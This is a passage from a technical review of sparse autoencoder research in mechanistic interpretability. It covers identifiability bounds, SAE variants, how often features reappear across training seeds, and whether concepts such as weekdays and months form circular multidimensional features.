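‖v − v′‖ ≤ 2(1 + 2/α)·2√k·ε/(ζ√(1 − δ)), where α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²)

and ζ measures how varied the coefficients are. The codes have a similar bound, and both bounds fall to zero with ε.

The proof uses the crossing planes described above. Activations with the same k active entries lie near a k-dimensional subspace. Both SAEs reconstruct them well, so each such subspace in one SAE nearly coincides with one in the other. Two subspaces that share a single entry cross along its direction, so the matching subspaces in the other SAE must cross along nearly the same line. Once the directions match, the approximate RIP makes the codes match too.

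While translating the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, Nelson and colleagues found that its condition on the coefficients was too weak. The condition required k sufficiently varied codes with the same active entries in the first SAE, but these codes must also share their active entries in the second. They fixed this and checked most of the corrected argument in Lean.

The theorem requires a far smaller error than SAEs achieve. For k = 40 and activations of length one, ε must be below about 0.007 even if the directions in S are exactly perpendicular. The standard SAE on Pythia had a mean squared error of 0.166, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.41. We can use the theorem to see what makes SAEs unstable, but not to certify that a particular SAE is stable.

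### Three changes to the SAE

Their starting point is the TopK SAE, which keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. Nelson and colleagues changed three things, one at a time:

1. AbsTopK keeps the k coefficients that are largest in absolute value, along with their signs. A standard SAE needs two nearly opposite directions to represent an increase and a decrease along one line.
2. The identifiable SAE (iSAE) adds a penalty based on the trace formula, applied to the 2k entries with the strongest responses to each input.
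3. The multistep version, iSAE-ME, also replaces the one-step encoder with five rounds of z ← AbsTopK(Mz + W(x − b)), where M is a learned matrix. Each round can correct the previous code for overlap between directions.

The experiments used several training seeds for each model, on both synthetic data and Pythia-160M's activations. Both data sets had 768 dimensions, and every SAE had 4,096 entries with 40 active. After the dictionaries from two runs are matched, code overlap is the number of entries active in both runs divided by the number active in either. Dictionary similarity is the average absolute cosine between matched directions.

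| Model | Synthetic: error | Code overlap | Dictionary similarity | Pythia: error | Code overlap | Dictionary similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.606 | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.813 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.935 | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.873 |
| iSAE | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.933 | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.858 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.797 |

Codes can differ even when dictionaries agree. On synthetic data, AbsTopK had a dictionary similarity of 0.935 but a code overlap of only 0.487. When Nelson and colleagues discarded the encoder and computed the codes with a standard sparse-coding algorithm, the overlap rose to 0.914. So the encoder caused most of the disagreement, and the multistep encoder removed it.

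On Pythia, the multistep encoder instead lowered the overlap slightly compared with plain TopK, to 0.375, which means that two runs share about 22 of their 40 active entries. Allowing negative coefficients improved stability most, raising the number of shared entries to about 31. Adding the penalty then reduced that number to about 28, although on the image model DINOv2 the penalty raised the overlap from 0.524 to 0.585. The sparse-coding algorithm did no better on Pythia. With AbsTopK's dictionaries, its overlap was 0.398, compared with 0.631 for the encoder.

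Dictionary size and the number of active entries were the same in both tests, so they can't explain the gap between 0.997 and 0.375. The synthetic data had an exact sparse code for every input, built from randomly chosen directions. When Nelson and colleagues made the true directions cluster, the overlap fell to 0.873. On Pythia, iSAE-ME had the lowest error of the four models but also the lowest overlap, so a better fit did not increase agreement between runs.

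Nelson and colleagues attribute most of the remaining instability to optimisation, meaning that runs stop at different solutions although a better, shared one exists. They also say the SAEs may be too small. Another possibility is that Pythia's activations are not sums of 40 fixed directions, for instance because some concepts lie on curves. Separate runs would then have no exact code to converge on, and a more flexible encoder would only give them more ways to approximate the data. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that near-perfect stability on synthetic data is a poor predictor of stability on a language model.

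Stability also didn't make the features more useful in every way. On a test that involved deleting features to remove a spurious correlation, TopK scored 0.381 and AbsTopK 0.330, though Nelson and colleagues note that the test may favour features that are never negative.

### Solving for each code

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, remove the encoder entirely. Their method, ConSDL, alternates between computing codes for the current dictionary and updating the dictionary:

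1. For each activation, an iterative algorithm finds the nonnegative code that minimises the reconstruction error plus the usual sparsity penalty.
2. The penalty makes the coefficients too small, so a second step refits them without it, using only the entries that are already active.
3. The dictionary update reduces the reconstruction error and penalises very similar directions that are active on the same input.

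Choi and colleagues showed why this can help by training TopK SAEs on synthetic data and then recomputing the codes without changing the dictionaries. With 3,072 entries, the average correlation with the true coefficients rose from 0.862 to 0.947. With 12,288 entries, the SAE had learned the wrong directions, and the correlation stayed at 0.023. Better codes can't correct a bad dictionary after training, so ConSDL uses them throughout training.

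ConSDL recovered the true dictionary and codes almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings, which varied the dictionary's size and how unevenly its entries were used. Across all methods and settings, runs that agreed more with each other tended to be closer to the truth, with a correlation of 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for codes. Choi and colleagues take this as support for relying on agreement when the truth is unknown. But their synthetic features were active independently of each other. In toy models with correlated features, like those in *Feature Hedging* and *Sparse but Wrong*, every run can learn the same wrong directions.

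They then compared ConSDL with six kinds of SAE on two image models and two language models, using three dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity. ConSDL's average dictionary similarity across seeds was 0.84, and the average correlation between matched coefficients was 0.78, which are 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best SAE on each measure. Nearly all of the advantage came from three of the four models. On the fourth, Pythia-160M, the correlation was 0.77 against 0.76 for an ordinary ReLU SAE, and the dictionary similarity was slightly below the best SAE's. Training ConSDL on Pythia-160M also took 8 to 10 times as long as training TopK.

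ConSDL has no encoder, so an inaccurate encoder can't explain why its dictionaries agree less on real activations than on synthetic ones. The mismatch between real activations and the sparse model is therefore a more plausible cause, although ConSDL's dictionary updates could still stop at different solutions.

The comparison included iSAE without the multistep encoder. Averaged over the four models, its dictionaries agreed slightly more than TopK's (0.77 against 0.73), but its coefficients agreed much less (0.43 against 0.69). By contrast, Nelson and colleagues found higher code overlap for iSAE on Pythia. Their overlap score depends mostly on entries that are often active, while the correlation used here to compare coefficients gives every entry the same weight. The training data and dictionary sizes also differed.

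Duplicate directions can also inflate an agreement score, because another run has several chances to match a direction that has several copies. Without the penalty on similar directions, ConSDL's dictionary similarity on the image model CLIP was 0.85 instead of 0.78, but nearly half of the dictionary's 12,288 directions were close copies of others. After Choi and colleagues removed the copies, the score fell to 0.78.

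Even perfect agreement would hold only for a given dictionary size and sparsity. On CLIP, a ConSDL dictionary with 3,072 entries had one direction for golden retrievers. A dictionary with 12,288 entries, more of them active, instead had six directions for features such as fur, tails and muzzles. Across the four models, 45–55% of the directions that were stable in the smaller dictionary had at least two close counterparts in the larger one. Sparsity alone doesn't determine which dictionary has the right level of detail.

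### Changing the network to suit the dictionary

Miller and colleagues change the network as well as the SAE. They took a pretrained TopK SAE for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 entries and 20 active at a time, and trained it further with a penalty on the squared inner products between its directions. They then froze the directions, inserted the SAE into the model so that all information at that layer passed through it, and fine-tuned the model on mathematical problems.

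They wanted to change one feature without affecting others, which should be easier when the directions are closer to perpendicular. To test this, they found features for 12 male first names and replaced one name's feature with another's while the model solved word problems. Over 3,960 trials, the new name appeared in the answer 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without it. The model solved about as many problems in both cases.

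The effect on the rest of the text was less clear. The score for how much of the original solution remained after the swap was 0.763 for the model without a penalty. The two weaker penalties lowered it to 0.746 and 0.730, and the strongest raised it to 0.773.

Nearly perpendicular directions could in principle make the codes unique. With 20 active features, the coherence condition requires a coherence (the largest overlap between any two directions) below 0.026, and Welch's bound allows one as low as 0.020 for 65,536 directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. But the penalty sums squared overlaps over random subsets of 1,024 directions, so it lowers typical overlaps. A single close pair can violate the condition while hardly affecting the sum.

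Miller and colleagues also did not test whether separate runs agree. All their SAEs started from the same pretrained SAE, and the features they report kept the same positions in the dictionary at every penalty strength. So the penalty didn't change what those features represent, but training from a new seed might not find them again.

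## Do sparse autoencoders that disagree on features agree on subspaces?

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different seeds usually disagree on many features. One may have missed something the other found, or they may have split the same subspace along different axes. For example, both might find the plane that represents compass headings but learn different directions within it. If the SAEs do share subspaces, interpreters could rely on those even where they can't rely on single features.

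### How many features do two runs share?

An early comparison, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), found that ReLU SAEs trained to reconstruct GPT-2's activations learned similar features from two seeds. SAEs trained to preserve the network's predictions instead learned quite different features from each seed. When these SAEs also had to reproduce the activations of later layers, they again learned similar features. Many sets of features can evidently lead to the same predictions, so training on predictions alone constrains the features less.

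Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, reported much less agreement for TopK SAEs. They trained two, each with 32,768 entries, on the output of an MLP in Pythia-160M. (The MLP is the part of a transformer block that processes each token separately.) Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed.

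Each SAE feature has an encoder direction, which detects it, and a decoder direction, which the SAE adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose matched the two SAEs' features one-to-one with the Hungarian algorithm, which maximizes total cosine similarity. They did this once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

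Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of features unique to one SAE. With nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight, and the trend suggested that this share would level off above zero. Larger dictionaries and more features active at once lowered agreement between seeds, while longer training raised it. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with the older penalty on the sum of the coefficients agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

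Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 for predicting when it was active, compared with an average of 0.72. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to divide activation space, not a list of the features that the model uses.

They attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the SAE's loss. If that fully explains it, the features might still be identifiable, because identifiability concerns only the best solutions. But this would be of little practical use, since nobody knows how to reach those solutions.

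### Can better training make features consistent?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that high consistency is attainable and that researchers should report it routinely. They measure consistency as the average absolute cosine between decoder directions after the best one-to-one matching. TopK SAEs with 16,384 entries on Pythia-160M reached 0.80.

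The 0.80 is not the share of features that agreed, so we can't compare it directly with the 42% on the same model. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave each type of SAE its highest consistency, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than a typical one.

Common features were more consistent than rare ones. The average similarity was 0.51 for features active on fewer than 2.4 per million tokens, and 0.96 for those active on more than 26,700 per million. Matched features with more similar directions also tended to have more similar descriptions. A language model rated the similarity of each pair's descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1.

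Song and colleagues used synthetic data to study the effect of dictionary size. When an SAE had 160 entries for 80 true features, its directions matched the true ones with a score of 0.95, but separate runs matched each other at only 0.77. They explain that several entries can fit one true feature about equally well, so different runs keep different ones. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because the comparison with the true features includes only the 80 best matches, while the comparison between runs includes all 160 entries. With 80 entries for 800 true features, the score against the true features fell to 0.75 and the score between runs fell to 0.60.

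Their finding that TopK SAEs are more consistent than ReLU ones contradicts Paulo and Belrose. In their experiments on Pythia, the ReLU SAEs had many rarely active features, which lowered their average score. In a synthetic test with 16 features in eight dimensions, TopK scored 0.97 and ReLU 0.63. But two random sets of 16 directions in eight dimensions would score about 0.6, so this ReLU SAE had barely recovered anything, and the test is little evidence about ReLU SAEs that work properly. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve differential equations, avoids this problem by reporting the score for two random dictionaries of the same size alongside the real one.

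### What counts as the same feature?

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so two matched directions can share only half of their squared length. Matches this close very rarely occur by chance in a large space. For a given direction in 768 dimensions, the best match among 16,384 random directions has a cosine of only about 0.14. The threshold therefore rules out chance matches in the full space, but it doesn't show that two features are the same.

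The value comes from Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), who used it for a different purpose in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They added single features from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. On GPT-2, features whose cosine similarity to their closest counterpart in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, so these features probably added information that the smaller SAE lacked. For SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the team set the threshold at 0.4.

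Whether the encoder directions must also match can matter more than the exact threshold. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, scored TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M both ways. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens of Gemma 2 2B's activations with one trained on 500 million:

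| Comparison | Looser rule | Features that pass it | Features that pass Paulo and Belrose's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jedryszek and Crook, standard training | Decoder cosine above 0.7 | under 10% | under 2% |
| Jedryszek and Crook, with a penalty on large weights | Decoder cosine above 0.7 | about 50% | about 35% |
| Ghosh and colleagues, 5 million tokens | Same partner in both matchings | 67% | 2% |
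| Ghosh and colleagues, 50 million tokens | Same partner in both matchings | 83% | 29% |

Jedryszek and Crook calculated their percentages over live features only, and at the sparsest setting their penalty left about 1,700 of the 16,384 features alive. The number of strictly shared features therefore grew much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to about 600.

In the experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, only 17% of the features passed the strict rule at 25 million tokens, even though reconstruction was already very close to that of the reference SAE. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE's features have stabilized.

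Their looser figures may be too high for a comparison between seeds. Two of their three example pairs have the same position in both dictionaries, which would almost never happen by chance, so the SAEs probably started from the same weights. That may be why the matchings still pair directions that have little in common, including one of these two pairs, whose similarity is below 0.2. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. Its makers told them that every SAE in it started from the same seed, which probably helped another team match features between neighbouring layers.

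### Features that change with dictionary size

Stable features can still change with dictionary size, as ConSDL's golden retriever direction showed. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with 768 to 98,304 entries on the same layer of GPT-2. In the SAE with 1,536 entries, 657 features had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768. One of these features responded to the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity with the nearest direction in the smaller SAE was about 0.3.

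Other features in the larger dictionaries seemed to combine several features from a smaller one. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with an example of three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six entries can represent each colour and each shape, so it needs two active entries for a blue square. An SAE with nine entries can represent every combination separately, so it needs only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine combinations, although they add no new information.

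To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large one. This "meta-SAE" rebuilt each direction from about four of its 2,304 entries. It split a feature for Albert Einstein, for example, into parts for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. The parts resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

If a "blue square" direction is a weighted sum of "blue" and "square", it lies in the plane they span. The two dictionaries then disagree on features but use the same subspace. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the directions, and the remaining 45% may include details that only the large dictionary captures.

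### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

With only two runs, we can't tell whether a feature that fails to reappear is rare across runs or was missed by chance. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 entries, with 64 active at a time, and was trained on the same billion tokens in the same order.

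For each feature of one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's. The fraction that did is the feature's reappearance probability. They called a feature stable if this probability was at least 95% (91 or more SAEs) and unstable if it was at most 5% (four or fewer). About 52% of the features were stable and 10% unstable, and the average probability was about 75%.

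Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also responded to spelling more often. Among features with good automatic descriptions, "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%. A typical unstable feature responded to words starting with "Tor", and a typical stable one to "so as to" and similar constructions.

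Next, Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random sets of features from the codes. Because unstable features are active less often, they deleted four unstable features for every stable one, which by the averages above removes about 1.6 times as many activations. Deleting the unstable features still barely affected the reconstruction, and it raised GPT-2's prediction error much less than deleting stable ones did. A feature with a large effect is thus less likely to be an accident of the seed. But a rare feature can have a large effect on the few inputs where it is active, and an average over all tokens would hide that.

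More training did not remove the unstable features. Their share fell early on and then levelled off near 8% at 10 billion tokens, while the stable share was still growing slowly. The type of SAE had a larger effect:

| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
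| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK (one dictionary for several values of k) | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

This supports Paulo and Belrose's finding that ReLU SAEs are more stable than TopK ones, although the ReLU SAEs also fit the data worst. More stable SAEs don't always fit worse, however. JumpReLU explained as much variance as TopK did with 80 active features and had a third as many unstable features, but it used slightly more active features.

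The 10% figure is specific to this layer and model. In dictionaries with 16,384 entries, the unstable share was 22% in layer 4 of GPT-2 and 1.3% in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Increasing the dictionary size to 65,536 entries raised the share from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M but lowered it from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2. Larger dictionaries therefore don't always make features less stable, contrary to the trend Paulo and Belrose saw.

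### Why one team found 30% and another 75%

An average reappearance probability of 75% means that, on average, another run contains a match for 75% of an SAE's features. This is the figure to set against Paulo and Belrose's 30%, since the 52% counts only features that reappear in nearly every run. The studies differ in the model, the dictionary size and the matching rule:

| Study | Model | Entries | Directions that must match | Average share found in another run |
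|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 32,768 | Decoder | at least 54% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, layer 7 | 16,384 | Decoder | 75% |

(The 54% is a lower bound, because 57% of the features in that row were stable and each of those reappeared in at least 95% of runs.)

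The model and dictionary size can't explain the whole gap. On Pythia-160M with 32,768 entries, the two results still differ by at least 12 percentage points. The gap is probably much larger, because the stable and unstable shares there (57% and 10%) are close to those on GPT-2, where the average was 75%. The encoder requirement probably explains part of the gap, given how many features failed it in Jedryszek and Crook's experiments. Paulo and Belrose also used the output of an MLP, while Gerasimov and colleagues used the activations between blocks.

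Gerasimov and colleagues let several features match the same partner, but this difference in method hardly matters. When they switched to one-to-one matching, the new set of matched features had a 98% overlap with the original. Paulo and Belrose also found that this choice made little difference.

### A network that has learned nothing

An untrained network is a useful control because it has no learned concepts to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, especially in the larger models, automatically generated descriptions of the features predicted their activity about as well as they did for trained models. When Heap and colleagues replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise, so that a word no longer had a consistent vector,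 the descriptions did little better than chance.

A random network still computes different activations for different words, so an SAE can find features that respond to single words, and those are easy to describe accurately. A high description score can therefore reflect the text rather than anything the network learned. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in trained networks but not in random ones.

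Feature stability distinguishes the trained network from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply over a wide range of cosine thresholds, although the feature descriptions could still score highly. Stable features in the trained network are therefore not just a by-product of the architecture and the training procedure. They could still be wrong in the same way in every run, as in the toy models where correlated features blend.

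### Pooling features from several runs

If stable features carry most of the information, we could collect them from several runs and drop the rest. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder directions of independently trained SAEs and removed near-duplicates, again with a cosine threshold of 0.7. They then built a new SAE from the 16,384 directions that reappeared most often and trained it briefly on about 2 million tokens.

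The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. An SAE built from the directions that reappeared least often did worse than one trained for the same time from random weights. Results on standard tests were mixed. The average description score rose from 0.818 to 0.850, but a score for how far the effect of deleting features is limited to one class of texts fell from 0.107 to 0.090.

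The selection guarantees that the dictionary starts out stable, so the brief training that follows is more informative. During training, some features drifted towards directions that reappear less often. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that unstable directions help with reconstruction and aren't just noise. Pooling also requires training several SAEs to obtain one.

### Twenty features in a plane

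Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic data to show how features could be unstable while their subspace is stable. The data had 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight randomly chosen features.

TopK SAEs trained on these data recovered the 80 features almost perfectly with every seed. The features learned for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, but the subspaces they spanned were more similar across seeds than random subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that an SAE can recover a subspace without recovering the individual features in it.

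However, rotation within the plane can't fully explain the 25%. If a second SAE had learned just four directions in the plane, spaced 90° apart, every feature in the plane would have matched one of them at a cosine threshold of 0.7. Many of the learned directions must therefore have pointed partly out of the plane, so the SAEs recovered it only approximately.

In a larger subspace, rotation alone could make features unstable. The SAEs on GPT-2 each had about 1,600 unstable features. If these pointed in random directions within a shared subspace of more than about 25 dimensions, fewer than about 5% would match a feature in another SAE.

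### Is the overlap on GPT-2 more than chance?

The subspace of the real unstable features is much larger than that. Gerasimov and colleagues measured its size by the effective rank, which counts dimensions according to how evenly the directions spread over them. If σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values of the matrix of decoder directions and pₖ is σₖ divided by their sum, then

effective rank = exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ)

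For example, a matrix with 100 equal singular values and the rest zero has an effective rank of 100. The effective rank of the unstable features was 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, depending on the cut-off for "unstable", compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable features. The unstable features are more concentrated than the stable ones, but they still spread over 450 to 500 dimensions.

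To compare two runs, Gerasimov and colleagues took the r leading directions of the first run's unstable features. They computed how much of the squared length of the second run's unstable features lay in the subspace these directions span. The result was close to the one for the second run's own leading directions, so they concluded that the subspace is reproducible.

They give no random baseline for this comparison, although they give one for the synthetic data. By the chance formula for subspace overlap, a random subspace with 500 dimensions would capture 65% on average. That baseline is too low if all SAE features, stable or not, tend to lie along the directions in which the activations vary most. A better baseline would be the share of the unstable features that lies in the leading subspace of another run's *stable* features.

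The close match between runs also has a simpler explanation. If each run drew its 1,600 unstable directions at random from the same elongated cloud, the two samples would have nearly the same leading directions, and each would fit the other almost as well as itself. The runs would then agree on the cloud's shape even though their features were not different axes for the same underlying concepts.

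A second test provides better evidence that the unstable features have something in common. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a logistic regression to distinguish unstable features from the others using only their decoder directions, then applied it to a different run. The classifier worked almost as well on that run, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.67 to 0.73, compared with about 0.2 for calling every feature unstable. So unstable features occupy a distinctive region of activation space that is much the same in every run. But a linear classifier only divides the space in two, so this result could come from a single direction along which unstable features tend to differ from the rest.

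It is therefore plausible but unproven that separate runs learn different axes for the same subspace in GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results support one mechanism but don't show that it produces every unstable feature.

Comparing small groups of features would be more informative, because small subspaces overlap little by chance. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes such a test for Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. The layer has 384 dimensions, so groups that each span ten dimensions would overlap by less than 3% by chance. As a check, comparing a plane with itself under rotated axes gave an overlap of 1.00. For features that respond to the 20 amino acids, the overlap between seeds was 0.85 when features were paired by decoder direction, but 0.36 when they were paired by the inputs that activate them. Even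 with a proper baseline, the answer can depend on how we choose the groups to compare.

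## Is a concept with several dimensions one subspace or many directions?

Separate SAEs can learn different axes for the same subspace only if some concepts take up more than one dimension. The days of the week are the standard example. In several language models, the average activations for the seven days lie near a circle, in calendar order. We could describe this as one two-dimensional feature or as seven directions, one per day, depending on what we count as a single feature.

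### A definition for features with several dimensions

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a feature as a function that assigns a vector f to every input on which the feature is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift split f into two parts, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions:

- Separable: a and b are independent.
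- Mixture: b is exactly zero on some of the inputs, and those inputs don't overlap with the rest.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it, either as a separable feature or as a mixture. The latitude and longitude of places might be separable, and dog breeds might be a mixture if each breed has its own direction.

Real data never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one variable reveals about another, and it is zero if they are independent. For a two-dimensional cloud, they try 1,000 angles and estimate the mutual information by sorting the points into a 40 × 40 grid. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around any line:

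M = max P( |v·f + c| < 0.1 · √E[(v·f + c)²] )

where the maximum is over the direction v and the offset c. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

The grid estimate is too high for small samples, so a rare feature can look harder to split than it is. Two independent, evenly spread coordinates would score roughly 0.4 bits with 1,000 points and 0.04 with 10,000. In their synthetic tests, Engels and colleagues treat features that score below 0.5 bits as probably separable.

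### Two meanings of "irreducible"

ISA also calls a group irreducible when it can't be split into independent parts, and both definitions make evenly spread compass headings a single two-dimensional feature. But ISA allows any invertible linear map, while Engels and colleagues allow only rotations. Suppose two independent uniform sources point along (1, 0) and (1, 1). ISA can separate them but no rotation can, so they form one irreducible feature under Engels and colleagues' definition. Whitening the data first would remove this difference, but Engels and colleagues only rescale the data as a whole.

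The mixture condition separates mutually exclusive concepts, which ISA has to merge. If "Monday" and "Tuesday" each have their own axis, the condition splits the plane they span, because the Tuesday coordinate is zero on every Monday. An SAE works more like the mixture condition than like ISA, since it favours directions that are active one at a time.

The strict definition does not always give a unique way to split a representation. If the seven days of the week lie at exact points on a circle, a line through any two of them contains two-sevenths of the data, so the points count as a mixture under the strict definition. There are 21 such lines, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one. The mixture index instead measures the degree to which the data are a mixture. It is about 0.29 for the seven points, 0.22 for an evenly filled circle and at least 0.5 for two equally common concepts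 that never occur together.

### Circles in GPT-2 and Mistral

To search for such features, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. They reasoned that an SAE with only two directions for a circle would have to activate both on nearly every input. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so the SAE should instead learn many neighbouring directions, which would form a cluster.

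They divided about 25,000 features from layer 7 of GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations from that cluster's features alone and used two indices to score planes spanned by neighbouring principal components. They had already found circles for days, months and years of the 20th century by eye. When they ranked the clusters by a combination of the two indices, days came 9th, months 28th and years 15th. When they combined the indices another way, months fell to 105th. In Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 clusters and found days and months again, but no other clear cases. They could not say whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

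They also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle to answer questions such as "two days from Monday". Moving a day's activation to another position on the circle changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation at that token.

### What later work has revised

Later studies confirm that the circles exist but question how models use them. *Arithmetic in the Wild* examines how Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August. The representation at the month's token is circular, but at the last token the model adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and only later converts 14 to February. When the relevant part of the activation was copied into an addition problem, the model usually answered 14 (or sometimes 114) and never a month. So the circle represents the input month, but the model doesn't find the answer by moving around it.

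Engels and colleagues had also suggested that points between two days might represent times of day, because "very early on Tuesday" lies slightly towards Monday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time of day, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size in a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

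Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", did not move activations around the circle either. The activations moved inwards along one day's spoke. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays are seven discrete states. Weekdays are a discrete concept, so the result may not apply to colours or temperatures. Even months may differ, since Engels and colleagues found that Mistral's activations for "winter" lay between those for December and January.

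The circle may also come from the text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the observation that how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them. They prove that word embeddings (vectors learned from such counts) then have the coordinates

a₁cos θ, a₁sin θ, a₂cos 2θ, a₂sin 2θ, …

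where θ is the time of year. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends this to other symmetries, including one that puts stars and planets on a sphere.

Each sine and cosine pair has equal weights, so PCA determines its plane but not the axes within it. The curve also extends outside the first plane. Under the decay in co-occurrence that Karkada and colleagues assume, a₂ is at least half of a₁ when the words are closely spaced. All the coordinates depend on the same θ, so ISA would return them as one irreducible group for a continuous concept. "The month plane" is then only the part of this group with the most variance.

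A circle can appear even when each month has its own direction. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained an autoencoder to compress lists of the words in a passage. Its twelve month directions formed a circle when projected onto their first two principal components, yet a linear decoder could recover each month's presence with an R² of 0.98. If the activations contained only one month at a time, represented as a point on the circle, R² could not exceed 2/11, or about 0.18. So the twelve directions must extend well beyond the plane of the circle.

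Prieto and colleagues distinguish this *presence coding* from *value coding*, where a network represents a quantity, such as an angle, because it uses that quantity in its computation. In a network trained on modular addition, keeping only the sine and cosine directions preserved 94% accuracy, while removing them reduced accuracy to 3%. Plots of the first two components can look the same for both kinds of coding, so distinguishing them requires tests like these.

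### Four, seven or twelve features for one circle

Suppose that a concept really does fill a circle of radius 1 evenly, and that an SAE covers it with evenly spaced directions and nonnegative coefficients. If only one direction may be active at a time, the SAE rebuilds each point from the nearest one. If two may be active, it can rebuild every point exactly from the two neighbours:

| Directions | Largest error, one active | Variance missed, one active | Average sum of coefficients, two active |
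|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 18% | 1.27 |
| 7 | 0.43 | 6.5% | 1.07 |
| 12 | 0.26 | 2.3% | 1.02 |

All three dictionaries span the same plane, and we can rotate each one by any angle without changing any number in the table, so none of them is the true one. How many directions an SAE learns depends on the error we tolerate, the number of active features and the penalty.

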